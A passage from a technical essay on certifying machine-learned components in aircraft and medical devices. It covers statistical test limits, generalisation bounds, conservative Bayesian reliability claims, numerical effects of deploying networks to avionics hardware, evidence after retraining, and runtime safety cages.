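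The result then depends on how well the simulator matches real use. If one real encounter in 10,000 involves a manoeuvre that the simulator never generates, the tests give no evidence of how the unit responds to it, and no number of them can support a failure probability below 10⁻⁴. The tester also needs an "oracle", a way to decide whether each answer was right. Looking back after nearly 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but say that doubts about the test equipment and the oracle now matter more.

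Littlewood and Strigini also object to two uses of their earlier argument. Some engineers concluded from it that nobody should attach probabilities to design faults at all. Others used it to defend aviation's software standard, arguing that since nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, the standard was right to require good practice instead. They reply that people can't choose between two sets of practices without asking which one makes accidents less likely, which is a question about probability. They also hadn't set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, though others often reported that they had. The failure rate that testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing its maker can afford.

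Other industries do use such tests. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, though such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop likewise concludes that testing avionics can put an upper limit on the rate of unsafe failures, but not a low enough one.

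### What counts as one test

The rule of 3/p needs independent tests, drawn from real operation, on a system that doesn't change. Camera data easily violates the first condition. The runway team has 9,600 test frames from 16 landings. If the network gets all of them right and the team counts frames, it can claim an error rate below 0.03% per frame. But an unusual runway surface affects every frame of a landing, so errors would occur in groups. If the team counts landings instead, it has 16 tests without an error and can claim only that fewer than 17% of landings contain one.

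The right unit depends on what the system does with the frames. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through the example of a camera system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. Loss of the warning is a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The safety analysis allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs, then halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign because an average flight passes two signs. The system checks 12 successive images and confirms a sign if enough of them contain a detection. From this, Pai derives how many detections the system should require, what share of signs it may miss and how often the network may miss a sign in a single image.

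If four detections in 12 images are enough and misses are independent, a network that misses the sign in one image out of five will detect it too few times with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁵, which is below the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. But as Pai stresses, a network with fixed weights errs systematically. Like the stop-sign detector that never finds one sign in 20, it may miss the same signs in every image. To test the limit without assuming anything about how misses in different images are related, the manufacturer needs about 15,000 separate passes of a sign, with a correct warning each time. The signs must also be varied enough to represent those at the airports where the aircraft will operate.

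Pai also expects the authorities to require a numerical failure target for learned components, in addition to the assurance level that conventional software gets.

Drawing tests from real operation matters because the failure rate depends on the network's surroundings as well as the network itself. Suppose the runway network errs in 1% of low-sun frames and never in others. If low sun makes up 1% of all frames, the overall error rate is one in 10,000. A pilot who lands towards the sunset most evenings may have low sun in 20% of frames, which makes the error rate 20 times as high. A manufacturer can recalculate the overall rate for another airfield only if it has recorded the results for each condition separately.

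The third condition rules out adding up results from different versions of the network. For example, a thousand landings without a failure using last year's weights do not count as tests of this year's weights.

### Bounds on generalisation

Machine-learning theory has its own way of setting such limits. A generalisation bound is a statement that, with a chosen confidence, the error on new inputs exceeds the error on a sample by no more than a certain amount. For a finished network and n independent test examples, the best-known bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

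```
true error ≤ observed error + sqrt( ln(1/α) / (2n) )
```

With 10,000 error-free tests and 95% confidence, the added term is √(2.9957 ÷ 20,000) = 0.0122, so the error rate is below about 1.2%. The rule for failure-free tests gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000), or about 0.03%. Both bounds are valid, but the first is about 40 times higher.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any error rate, including 50%, where the number of errors varies most from sample to sample. It doesn't take into account that results vary much less when a network almost never fails. Its limit also shrinks only as 1/√n, so supporting a failure probability of 10⁻³ takes 1.5 million clean tests instead of 2,995. An assessor who receives a "generalisation bound" should therefore ask which formula the applicant used, because the wrong one can make good evidence look inadequate.

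Bounds that start from the training data are weaker still. Training picks the network that fits those examples best, so its error on them is no fair sample. The bound must cover every network that training might have picked. If there are M of them, a simple version is:

```
true error ≤ training error + sqrt( (ln M + ln(1/α)) / (2n) )
```

One collision-avoidance network has 13,305 weights and biases. If each takes up 32 bits, M is 2 to the power 425,760, and ln M is about 295,000. With a million independent training examples, the added term is 0.38. Even if the network made no training errors, the bound would only show that it is wrong less than 38% of the time. For a runway network with a million weights and 28,800 training frames, the added term is almost 20, which makes the bound useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

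Tighter bounds use more information. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) refers to bounds that depend on how developers built, trained and verified the network. But a test set that the developers never saw avoids the difficulty. By then only one network is left to judge, so the 0.03% doesn't depend on the number of weights.

EASA requires applicants to state a quantifiable bound, and "generalisation guarantee" was one of the three subjects of its MLEAP project. For the project, Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis spent two years assessing methods and tools on complex aviation cases. EASA used the first findings in its 2024 concept paper and expects the final report to support its rulemaking. Its announcement of the results does not name a specific bound for applicants to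 adopt, so they must still propose and defend their own.

### The chance that no fault is left

These calculations include no credit for careful data collection, independent label checks or proofs. Standards commonly give that credit by assuming that stricter practices produce a lower failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini consider this a confusion, because good practice aims to leave no faults. A record of good practice can therefore support a probability that the program is free of faults, but it has no particular connection with a failure rate such as 10⁻⁵.

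Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call a program with no such faults "perfect". A perfect program will never cause a critical failure, however long people use it, but it may still break requirements that don't matter for safety. The idea grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. One had about 100,000 lines of code, which nobody could plausibly call fault-free, so the requirement was that it fail less than once in 1,000 demands. The other was hard-wired and simple enough that someone could conceivably claim it was perfect. An assessor might not accept that claim as certain but could give it a probability.

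A given program either has a fault or doesn't, so Littlewood and Rushby define the probability that it is perfect as the share of perfect programs among all those the same development process might have produced. With a neural network, developers can produce more members of this set by training it again from different random starting weights.

A claim of fault-freeness is valuable because a fault-free program never fails. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) gives the example of a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure that it will never fail, an assessor could ask for evidence that it fails less than once in 100,000 demands, which takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. A 90% probability that the system is fault-free gives at least the same assurance.

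Few assessors would stop there, because the remaining 10% might hide a fault that shows up every week. Tests can deal with that possibility. Suppose the assessor starts with a 0.9 probability that the unit is fault-free, and assumes that otherwise it fails once in 10,000 demands. It then passes 10,000 tests. A faulty unit would do that with probability (1 − 10⁻⁴)^10,000 = 0.37, and a fault-free one always would. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that it is fault-free is:

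```
0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) = 0.96
```

The answer depends heavily on the assumed failure rate of a faulty unit. If a faulty unit fails once in a million demands, it passes 99% of such test campaigns, and the same calculation raises 0.9 only to 0.901. If the assessor instead knows nothing and treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely for a faulty unit, the 10,000 clean results raise 0.9 to 0.99999, because almost any such unit would have failed early in the test. This assumption looks very cautious, since it means that a faulty unit fails on half of all demands on average, but Strigini and Povyakalo warn that an assumption that is pessimistic before the tests can be dangerously optimistic after them.

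### Assuming the worst

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids choosing the failure rate. The assessor states only the part of the prior belief that the evidence supports, here the 0.9. The method then finds the remaining assumptions that make the forecast as bad as possible. For a forecast of failure-free operation, Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the worst case is a single failure probability q for all the faulty units:

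```
R = (P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)^(past + future))
    / (P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)^past)
```

P is the prior probability of being fault-free, "past" the number of clean demands so far, and R the chance that the next "future" demands will also be clean. A very large q can't be the worst case, because the tests would have exposed it, and neither can a very small one, because it would do no harm. The worst q lies in between. After 10,000 clean demands, these are the guaranteed forecasts:

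| Prior probability of being fault-free | Chance of no failure in the next 10,000 demands | In the next 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 93% |
| 0.99 | 99.7% | 99.3% |

With Littlewood and Strigini's formula for complete ignorance, the two figures would be 50% and 9%. Even a one-in-two prior chance that the unit is fault-free therefore improves the forecast a great deal. Over longer periods the forecast falls back towards the prior, so the tests mainly give confidence in the early part of the unit's life. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends this work by searching collections of such problems for the worst forecast.

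A single failure invalidates the argument, because the probability that the product is fault-free drops to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo think this is how it should be. When a product that people believed practically immune to design faults fails because of one, its users normally take it out of service. The repaired version is a new product and needs a new prior.

The 0.9 is the weak point, because software assessors seldom get the feedback they would need to judge it well. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people judge probabilities well when they make many forecasts and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. A company could point to its earlier products instead. If it starts with no prior view of its process and all n of its products have been fault-free, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will be too, so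 it needs eight to reach 0.9. The eight must also be similar to the new product, and nobody can be certain that they were fault-free, only that they ran for a long time without trouble. Few makers of neural networks for aircraft have eight comparable products with long service records. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues look for cautious ways to use experience with earlier products.

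### Can a camera network be fault-free?

For the collision-avoidance networks, "fault-free" can mean that the network agrees with the table in every state on the table's grid, or that it violates none of the constraints on a list.

Zhao and colleagues apply conservative Bayesian inference to neural networks that classify camera images. They treat a network's error on new inputs as its probability of failure on demand, and they divide that error into three parts. The first, the Bayes error, would remain even in the best possible classifier, for example because people disagree about what an image shows. The second arises because the network's architecture can't represent that best classifier, and the third because training doesn't find the best weights for the architecture. Developers can hope to reduce the last two parts to zero, and Zhao and colleagues call a network "possibly perfect" in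 this sense.

The main advantage of perfection is a lower limit on the probability of failure-free operation that holds however long the system runs. Under this definition, that limit falls towards zero as the system keeps running. If the Bayes error is one frame in 1,000 and errors are independent, a one-minute approach of 600 frames has only a 55% chance of containing no error.

Two changes make the idea more useful. The first is to define faults by their consequences, as Strigini and Povyakalo do by counting only those that violate a safety requirement. The runway system might be safe as long as it never misplaces the runway for more than a second, in which case errors in single ambiguous frames would not be failures. The second is to claim a tiny failure probability instead of zero, which they call "quasi-fault-freeness". If the 0.9 applies to a failure probability of at most one in ten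 million per approach, the 97% in the table hardly changes. If it applies to one in 10,000, the guaranteed chance of 10,000 approaches without a failure can't exceed 37%.

The 0.9 still needs supporting evidence, and Zhao and colleagues suggest formal verification as one source. In their example, the inputs lie along a line and are all equally likely. A tool proves that the network gives the same answer throughout a small region around each tested input. If these regions cover all but a share ε of the line, and the answers at the tested inputs are correct, the error rate is at most ε. The tool might be wrong, or the correct answer might change within a region, so the assessor gives this bound only some probability θ of being true. The assessor then uses ε and θ as the prior, and failure-free operation adds to the evidence.

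The collision-avoidance networks come close to this case because they have only five inputs, so proofs can cover large regions. With camera images, the proved regions are so small that almost every new image falls outside them, which makes ε almost 1 and leaves the prior with no information.

Zhao and colleagues leave several parts of the method open, including how to choose θ and how to connect most other development work with the error rate. They expect to need expert judgement and records of similar networks, and offer the method as a supplement to other safety arguments. The NASA study of confidence calculations is a reason to be careful with any value of θ an expert supplies. Reporting the result for several values helps the assessor see how much a claim depends on that judgement, for example if it holds at θ = 0.9 but not at 0.7.

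For the runway network, the most defensible failure rate currently comes from counting landings. If 3,000 varied landings produce no dangerous errors, the manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that the network makes fewer than one such error per 1,000 landings. That is far from enough if a dangerous error would be catastrophic, so the rest of the protection has to come from outside the network.

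## When does a changed network need new evidence?

The runway network's 3,000 landings are evidence for one set of weights running on one computer, and manufacturers change both. They move the trained network to the aircraft's hardware and retrain it when new data arrives, and some would like it to keep learning in flight. Any of these changes can introduce a fault that the existing evidence doesn't cover. Repeating all the work each time would be so expensive that manufacturers might hesitate to correct known faults, so they need a way to show which evidence still holds.

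### From the training computer to the aircraft

Engineers train networks on large servers, with software such as PyTorch or Keras. An aircraft's computer is smaller, often older, and can't run this software, so the engineers have to convert the network.

Engineers first export the network to an exchange format, often ONNX, which lists the operations, their connections and the weights. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) point out that ONNX describes the operations mathematically but doesn't define what happens when a result is too large for its number format. For example, an 8-bit integer can hold values from −128 to 127. If a calculation adds 1 to 127, one computer may return 127 and another −128.

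Engineers may also quantise the network, which means storing its numbers in fewer bits. With 8 bits, weights between −1 and 1 could be stored as multiples of 1/127. A weight of −0.37 then becomes −47/127, or about −0.3701. Each weight can be off by up to half a step, or 0.0039, so a unit that adds up 50 inputs of up to 1 each can be off by almost 0.2. In the collision-avoidance networks, the best two scores are often close together, so rounding errors could change which one is best.

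A compiler then translates the program into the processor's instructions, and may reorder or merge operations to save time. Larger networks also need an accelerator, a chip built for multiplying matrices. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) describes an open design that multiplies 8-bit inputs by 8-bit weights, adds the products in 32 bits and truncates each sum to 8 bits. If truncation keeps only the lowest eight bits, a sum of 300 becomes 44, so the engineers have to scale the sums first. In its standard version, the chip handles weights in blocks of 16 by 16. The compiler must pad matrices of other sizes with zeros, cut them into blocks and put the results back in the right order. A mistake in any of these steps changes the network that runs on the aircraft, even if every weight in the file is correct.

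### When the order of addition matters

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000. The result of a sum can therefore depend on its order:

```
(1e8 + 1) − 1e8 = 0
(1e8 − 1e8) + 1 = 1
```

In exact arithmetic, both lines equal 1. A network performs thousands of additions for each answer, and their order depends on the compiler and the chip. A processor that handles two numbers at a time may add the odd-numbered and even-numbered products separately and then combine the two sums, while an accelerator adds the products block by block.

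Many verification tools model a network's arithmetic as exact. Such a tool can prove that a unit computing ReLU(10⁸ + x − 10⁸) has a positive output for every positive x. But a computer that evaluates the expression from left to right in 32-bit floating point outputs 0 for every x from 0 to 4. The proof is correct for exact arithmetic, but it does not apply to the function that runs on the aircraft.

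Few real networks have such extreme weights. Ordinary rounding errors are tiny, but they can still decide which of two nearly equal scores is higher. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) found inputs that changed a network's answer where a complete verifier had declared the network robust. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier reported false proofs. Their work matters most where somebody might tamper with a network, but an assessor can't assume that a proof over real numbers holds for the rounded arithmetic on a chip.

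A manufacturer can allow for rounding by proving a constraint with a margin. The original constraint only requires COC's score to be greater than the lowest score throughout the head-on range, so a proof of it alone doesn't rule out a violation after rounding. Suppose a tool instead proves that COC's score exceeds the lowest score by more than 0.01 throughout that range, and a separate analysis shows that rounding never moves a score by more than 0.001. Rounding can then reduce the difference by at most 0.002, so the difference in the aircraft is still more than 0.008 and the original constraint holds.

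Integer sums are exact unless a result overflows, so the order of addition doesn't change them. Quantising the weights to integers rounds them, but only once, before the final tests, so the tests include the effect of the rounding.

### Exact copies and error budgets

The safest way to carry evidence over to the aircraft is to make an exact copy, which gives the same output as the trained network down to the last bit. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail at which two versions of a network can agree:

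- SL0 fixes the mathematical formulas.
- SL1 adds the number format and the behaviour when a result doesn't fit.
- SL2 adds the order of all operations and the approximations for functions such as the exponential.
- SL3 adds what the hardware does, including how it rounds and which operations it merges. Two versions that agree at this level give identical outputs.

To match the training software at SL3, engineers may have to work out everything it does internally, and its makers update it regularly. The engineers could instead repeat all the tests on the aircraft's computer. Valot and colleagues propose a third option, an error budget. If the trained network performs better than required, engineers can use that margin to allow for differences between it and the version on the aircraft.

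They applied this to an early version of a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Its largest error on the test data was 0.55 in the model's units, and the limit was 1.0. If no output changes by more than about 0.44 in the aircraft, the largest error stays within the limit. Other requirements left less room. The strictest concerned R², the share of the variation in the true values that the estimates explain. It had to be at least 0.83, the trained network reached 0.841, and Valot and colleagues calculated that the outputs could differ by at most 0.008. They then measured the largest difference for several number formats on 4,288 samples:

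| Number format | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | 0.0000006 | Yes |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (11 bits of precision) | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16 (8 bits of precision) | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

The 32-bit version had the same largest difference on a server and on an aircraft-type processor. The other formats ran only on the server.

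The figure of 0.008 is too generous. It comes from this formula for the mean squared error, on which R² depends. Here ε is the largest difference between the two versions:

```
increase in mean squared error ≤ ε² + 2ε × |average error|
```

Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average, but differences between the trained network and the aircraft's version can make both errors larger. Suppose the trained network is off by +1 in one case and −1 in another, so its average error is 0. If the aircraft's version is off by +1.1 and −1.1, ε is 0.1 and the formula allows the mean squared error to increase by 0.01, but it actually rises from 1 to 1.21. A safe formula uses the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs. With the published value of 0.053, the limit falls to about 0.003. The 32-bit version still meets it by a factor of about 4,000, but the 16-bit floating-point version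 is borderline.

The method also needs a reliable value for ε, but the largest difference found in 4,288 samples may not be the largest possible. Valot and colleagues leave proving a limit on the difference to future work.

### The helicopter weight estimator

Helicopters have no on-board sensor for their own weight, so crews add up deliberately pessimistic estimates for the empty aircraft, fuel, passengers and cargo. A more accurate figure could improve terrain warnings and help mechanics judge how long parts will last.

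*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes the later version of the network, which estimates the helicopter's weight during take-off. Its inputs are 14 measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power, each taken at 25 moments half a second apart. The team assumed assurance level C. The average error had to be below 3% of the maximum take-off weight, and on 2,110 test samples it was 1.9%.

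For this version, the team required an exact copy. It built the software in nine configurations for two avionics processors, with different compilers and number formats. In eight of them, every output on the test data matched the reference exactly. The ninth failed because the compiler had used a fused multiply-add, an instruction that multiplies and adds but rounds only once, at the end. For example, in decimal arithmetic with three significant digits, the product 1.01 × 1.01 is 1.0201, which rounds to 1.02, and subtracting 1.02 gives 0. The fused instruction subtracts before it rounds and gives 0.0001. When the team switched off this instruction, the same compiler produced an exact copy.

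The fused result is usually more accurate, but it differs from the one the team had tested. Because the team required identical outputs, it could reuse its existing performance results without calculating an error budget. A 16-bit build, however, can only match a reference that also uses 16 bits, so the change of format needs its own evidence. The 2,110 matching outputs also don't prove that outputs would match for every other input, although they are good evidence when the code performs the same operations in the same order.

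The team also changed the network's design to suit the hardware. The original used ReLU functions in a loop that runs once per time step, so its internal values had no upper limit. The new version clamps most of them between 0 and 1, so the network's internal memory grows by at most 1 per step and never exceeds 25. Clamping makes overflow much easier to rule out, but it also changes the network's answers. Valot and colleagues note that the clamped version may miss its accuracy requirement and need more training. Test results therefore count as evidence only if they come from the clamped network.

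### Trusting the tools

If a team relies on a tool's output without checking it, a fault in the tool can become a fault in the aircraft. Tool qualification means showing that the tool is reliable enough for that use. A code generator can insert faults, so it needs stricter evidence than a test program, which can only miss them.

Valot and colleagues generated their C code with Scade, a modelling tool with a code generator qualified under the aviation standard DO-330, so they didn't test the code against its detailed design. Engineers had drawn the early version's model in Scade by hand because the available open-source generators couldn't handle this type of network. In the later project, reviewers had to compare the hand-made model with the exported network.

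A team can use unqualified tools if it checks what they produce. A script extracts the weights from the ONNX file, and the aircraft's computer verifies their checksum each time it starts. The checksum detects later corruption of the weights, but if the script extracted the wrong weights, their checksum would still be valid. The comparison of outputs on the aircraft's processor would reveal that mistake and most compiler faults.

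For the accelerator, Faure-Gignoux and colleagues replaced TVM, a widely used compiler. TVM makes so many transformations that engineers can hardly trace a number in the result back to the original network. The replacement writes out an intermediate result after each step, so a reviewer can check the padding separately from the cutting. The team has used it to run a small image network, but only on simulators of the chip.

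### What retraining leaves intact

After an ordinary software change, engineers carry out a change-impact analysis. They identify what changed, follow the trace links to everything that depends on it, and decide which evidence to renew. They can do the same for a network if they treat the weights, data, code and hardware as separate items:

| Change | Evidence that may still hold | Evidence to renew |
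|---|---|---|
| New compiler or processor | Data records, training log, tests of the trained network | Comparison with the trained network, execution time, rounding margins in proofs |
| New weights under the same data requirements | Verification of the code, operational design domain, labelling rules | Performance tests, proofs, comparison on the target hardware |
| Data from new conditions, such as snow | Verification of the code | Hazard analysis, domain, completeness of the data, and everything that depends on the weights |
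| New camera | Analysis of what happens if the runway function fails | Nearly everything else, because the old images no longer represent what the network will see |

The weight estimator's design can reduce the new evidence needed after retraining. Valot and colleagues store the network's weights in a separate data file, so retraining leaves the program unchanged. They also limit the overall size of the weights in each layer and use bound propagation to show that the program's internal values stay within range. If the retrained weights are within the limit, the evidence against overflow still holds, but this doesn't establish that the estimates are right.

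Change-impact analysis gives little help within the network. Retraining may shift every weight, so engineers can't pick out the tests that the change might have affected and have to repeat them all. If they instead change the advisory for 12 states in a correction table and leave the weights alone, they know that the advisories in all other states are the same as before.

Regression testing means repeating old tests to find out whether a change has broken something that used to work. Suppose the old runway network was wrong on 200 of 10,000 frames and the retrained one is wrong on 150. The retrained network may have corrected 50 of the old errors and introduced none, or it may have corrected all 200 and introduced 150 new ones, perhaps all on wet runways. The engineers therefore need to compare the two versions frame by frame.

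### Twenty candidates and one test set

Retraining usually produces more than one new network. A team may train 20 candidates, run each on the hidden test set and release one that passes. Passing is then weaker evidence that the network is reliable. A network that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 5% chance of passing all 2,995 tests required to show that it fails less often than that. If all 20 candidates are that bad and have unrelated faults, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

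To keep the total risk at 5%, the team has to allow for the number of candidates, k:

```
k × (1 − p)^n ≤ α
n ≈ ( ln k + ln(1/α) ) / p
```

For one candidate and α = 0.05, the formula gives about 3/p tests. For 20 candidates, the ln k term adds about 3/p more, so the team needs about 6/p. At p = 10⁻³, that means 5,989 tests instead of 2,995. The formula holds even if the candidates share some faults.

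It also works if the team trains the candidates one after another, as long as the testers report only "pass" or "fail" and the team stops at the first pass. Only one sequence of results, 19 failures, then leads to the twentieth candidate. More detailed reports give the team more ways to adapt to the test set. If each failed candidate gets one of ten grades, the results could lead the team to any of about 10¹⁹ networks by the twentieth attempt, and by the same reasoning the team needs about 47/p tests. If the testers hand over the failing cases, the team needs a new test set.

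A new test set for every candidate would prevent this kind of adaptation, but 20 bad candidates would still have 20 chances to pass. The solution that needs the least test data is to choose the best candidate on the validation data and run only that one on the hidden set. The requirement then stays at 3/p.

### Approving the procedure in advance

Medical device manufacturers need a way to handle frequent updates, because hospitals buy new scanners and treat different patients over time. In 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan", in which the manufacturer describes future changes when it applies for approval of the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

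The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, first issued in final form in December 2024, calls for a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for making them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each update. The assessment also explains how the protocol controls the risks.

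Suppose a company sells a network that detects bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanner models. The protocol could require the new version to find at least 95% of bleeds on each scanner in a hidden test set, and to do no worse than the old version on any group of patients. It would also state how the company tells hospitals about an update and how it withdraws a bad one. If the new version finds only 93% on one of the scanners, the company can't release it under the plan. To make the network detect tumours as well, the company has to apply again, because the plan can't extend the device's intended use.

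The FDA thus approves a procedure before it has produced any networks. This is a process argument, which Kurd and Kelly consider weak, but the plan also requires a test of each finished version. The protection it gives depends on those tests. If a company releases an update every month and tests each one at 95% confidence, bad versions have 20 chances to pass in less than two years. A good plan therefore limits the total risk across all updates and states when the company must replace the test data.

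### Why a certified aircraft network doesn't learn

A network that learns in flight changes without a change control procedure. Valot and colleagues note that EASA's 2024 guidance and the draft standard address networks that finish training before flight. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) reports that the FAA's roadmap separates "learned" from "learning" AI and calls for extra oversight of learning AI through runtime monitoring and continued safety evaluation.

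Certification assumes that every aircraft matches the approved design. If 1,000 aircraft learn from their own flights, they soon contain 1,000 different networks, and nobody has tested these networks or checked the new examples and labels. If an aircraft always lands at the same airport, its network may get better at recognising the runways there and lose the ability to recognise others. One of Kurd and Kelly's safety criteria rules out this loss by requiring that valid answers stay valid while the network learns.

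### Learning within fixed bounds

Kurd and Kelly designed their "safety critical artificial neural network" to meet that criterion. It represents its behaviour as fuzzy rules, such as "if the shaft speed is high, set the fuel flow to about 65". When the speed is between "medium" and "high", the rules for both apply partly, and the network outputs a weighted average of their fuel flows. Learning can change the rules only within limits set by the hazard analysis.

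A simplified version shows why this works. Each rule i has a weight w_i, which depends on the input x, and an output c_i, which learning can change only between a lower limit l_i and an upper limit u_i:

```
y(x) = Σ w_i(x) × c_i / Σ w_i(x)

Σ w_i(x) × l_i / Σ w_i(x)  ≤  y(x)  ≤  Σ w_i(x) × u_i / Σ w_i(x)
```

Suppose "medium" is centred on a speed of 75% and "high" on 95%. At 90%, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. If learning can set the "medium" output between 40 and 50 and the "high" output between 60 and 70, the result at 90% lies between 55 and 65, whatever the network learns. Engineers can prove this before the first flight, and the proof remains valid for the life of the engine. If the rules overlap, the output also changes smoothly with speed.

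*Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd and Kelly, 2005) applies the design to a jet engine. The main hazard is surge, a violent disturbance of the airflow that can cause a loss of thrust or destroy the engine. As an engine wears, its best settings change, so a controller with fixed settings becomes less efficient. Kurd and Kelly found that their network could adapt to this wear and was more cost-efficient than conventional approaches. They tested it on a simulated engine, so the efficiency gain still needs confirmation on a real one. The bounds don't depend on the simulation in the same way, because they hold for anything the network learns, provided the hazard analysis that produced them is sound.

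### Would it scale?

The York researchers later identified two serious limitations. In *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues point out that fixed bounds can suddenly become wrong. In normal operation, their example engine keeps a surge margin of 6.6% and aims for a turbine blade temperature of 813 °C. If the pilot needs all available thrust to avoid a collision, the acceptable values become 1% and 1,730 °C. A network confined to the normal bounds would protect the engine but might prevent the pilot from avoiding the collision.

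They also report that engineers can't practically determine such bounds for controllers with several inputs. If each input has three levels and each combination needs a rule, a collision-avoidance network with five inputs needs 243 rules, and someone has to justify an upper and a lower limit for each. The weight estimator has 350 inputs, so it would need about 10¹⁶⁷ rules. A network could use fewer rules if they were placed only where it has data, but each rule would then cover a larger range of situations and its limits would be harder to justify. Several adaptive controllers on one engine also affect each other, so bounds that are safe for each controller alone may not be safe together.

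Kurd and colleagues propose that the engine calculate new bounds in flight. An on-board model would predict the risks, a search program would look for settings that reduce the most urgent one, and a further check would reject unsafe settings. This makes the on-board model critical to safety. If it predicts the wrong blade temperature, the check may accept a setting that destroys the engine. The model also has to give an answer before the situation changes again. Kurd and colleagues present the framework as unfinished.

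Bounded learning therefore looks feasible for a controller with one or two inputs, where an engineer can draw the permitted band on paper. It does not work for camera networks that learn in flight. The manufacturer can instead collect data from the fleet, retrain the network on the ground and release a tested version to all aircraft.

### Watching the fleet

Evidence can also become outdated even when the network stays the same. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* recommends monitoring the network's inputs and outputs in service and comparing them with the behaviour established during training. It also finds that practical guidance for this phase is vague or leaves the work to developers and operators.

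Such monitoring can detect data drift, in which the inputs change. The runway network's images may start to include more snow, or a new type of runway light. In concept drift, the inputs look normal but the right answer for them has changed. Suppose an operator fits more efficient rotor blades to its helicopters. The same engine power then lifts more weight, so the estimator gives too low a weight even though every measurement is within its usual range. To detect this, the operator needs to get the right answer from another source, for example by weighing a helicopter during maintenance, and compare it with the estimate.

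The weight estimator's software records data for this purpose and marks its output as invalid when an input lies outside the operational design domain. The manufacturer can count these events. If the domain was expected to cover 99.9% of flights but the fleet leaves it on 3%, the analysis of how pilots use the system was wrong.

Errors are harder to count, because someone has to notice them. For the runway network, the manufacturer could compare the reported position with the aircraft's recorded track after each landing. Suppose the manufacturer had claimed fewer than one dangerous error per 1,000 landings and finds three in the first 500. If the true rate were one per 1,000, three or more errors would occur only about 1.4% of the time. Before the aircraft enters service, the manufacturer should decide how many errors are too many, because after a loss it would have a motive to explain the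 errors away.

Some findings should reopen the approval straight away:

- A dangerous failure traced to the network, even if the claimed rate allows for one.
- More errors than the claimed rate can plausibly explain, overall or in one condition such as low sun.
- Operation outside the domain, or a mix of conditions that differs from the one behind the failure rate.
- A change elsewhere in the aircraft that affects the inputs or the right answers, such as a new camera, a software update in a sensor or different rotor blades.
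- A fault in a tool that produced evidence. If a verifier turns out to be unsound, every proof that relied on it needs checking, including those for aircraft that have flown for years without trouble.
- A mistake in the original data, such as the faulty labelling rule for glare, whether or not an aircraft has failed.

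## Can a system be certified if its network is sometimes wrong?

Testing alone can't show that the runway network is safe enough if one error could destroy an aircraft. But the authority certifies the aircraft, so the network may be wrong as long as something else keeps its errors from doing harm. Under this approach, called fault tolerance, the manufacturer has to show that a simpler component stops every dangerous output, rather than that a network with a million weights never produces one. A handbook from the European space-standards body, ECSS (2024), treats an AI function as one part of a complete system and calls the protection around it a "safety cage".

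### Output limits and safety bags

The simplest protection is a fixed limit. Suppose a network sets the speed of a driverless truck in a port, and a limiter caps every command at 1 metre per second. The manufacturer has to show that this speed is safe wherever the truck may go and that no command can bypass the limiter. Nobody needs to examine the network, but the truck is very slow. A fixed limit is useless for collision avoidance, because each of the five advisories is right in some encounters and dangerous in others.

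A safety bag is a limit that depends on the situation. It is a separate computer, built to its own specification, that passes on only those commands it can confirm to be safe. It doesn't need to know which command is best. On the truck, a laser scanner could measure the clear distance d ahead, and the safety bag would allow a speed v only if the truck could still stop in time:

```
v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ d
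```

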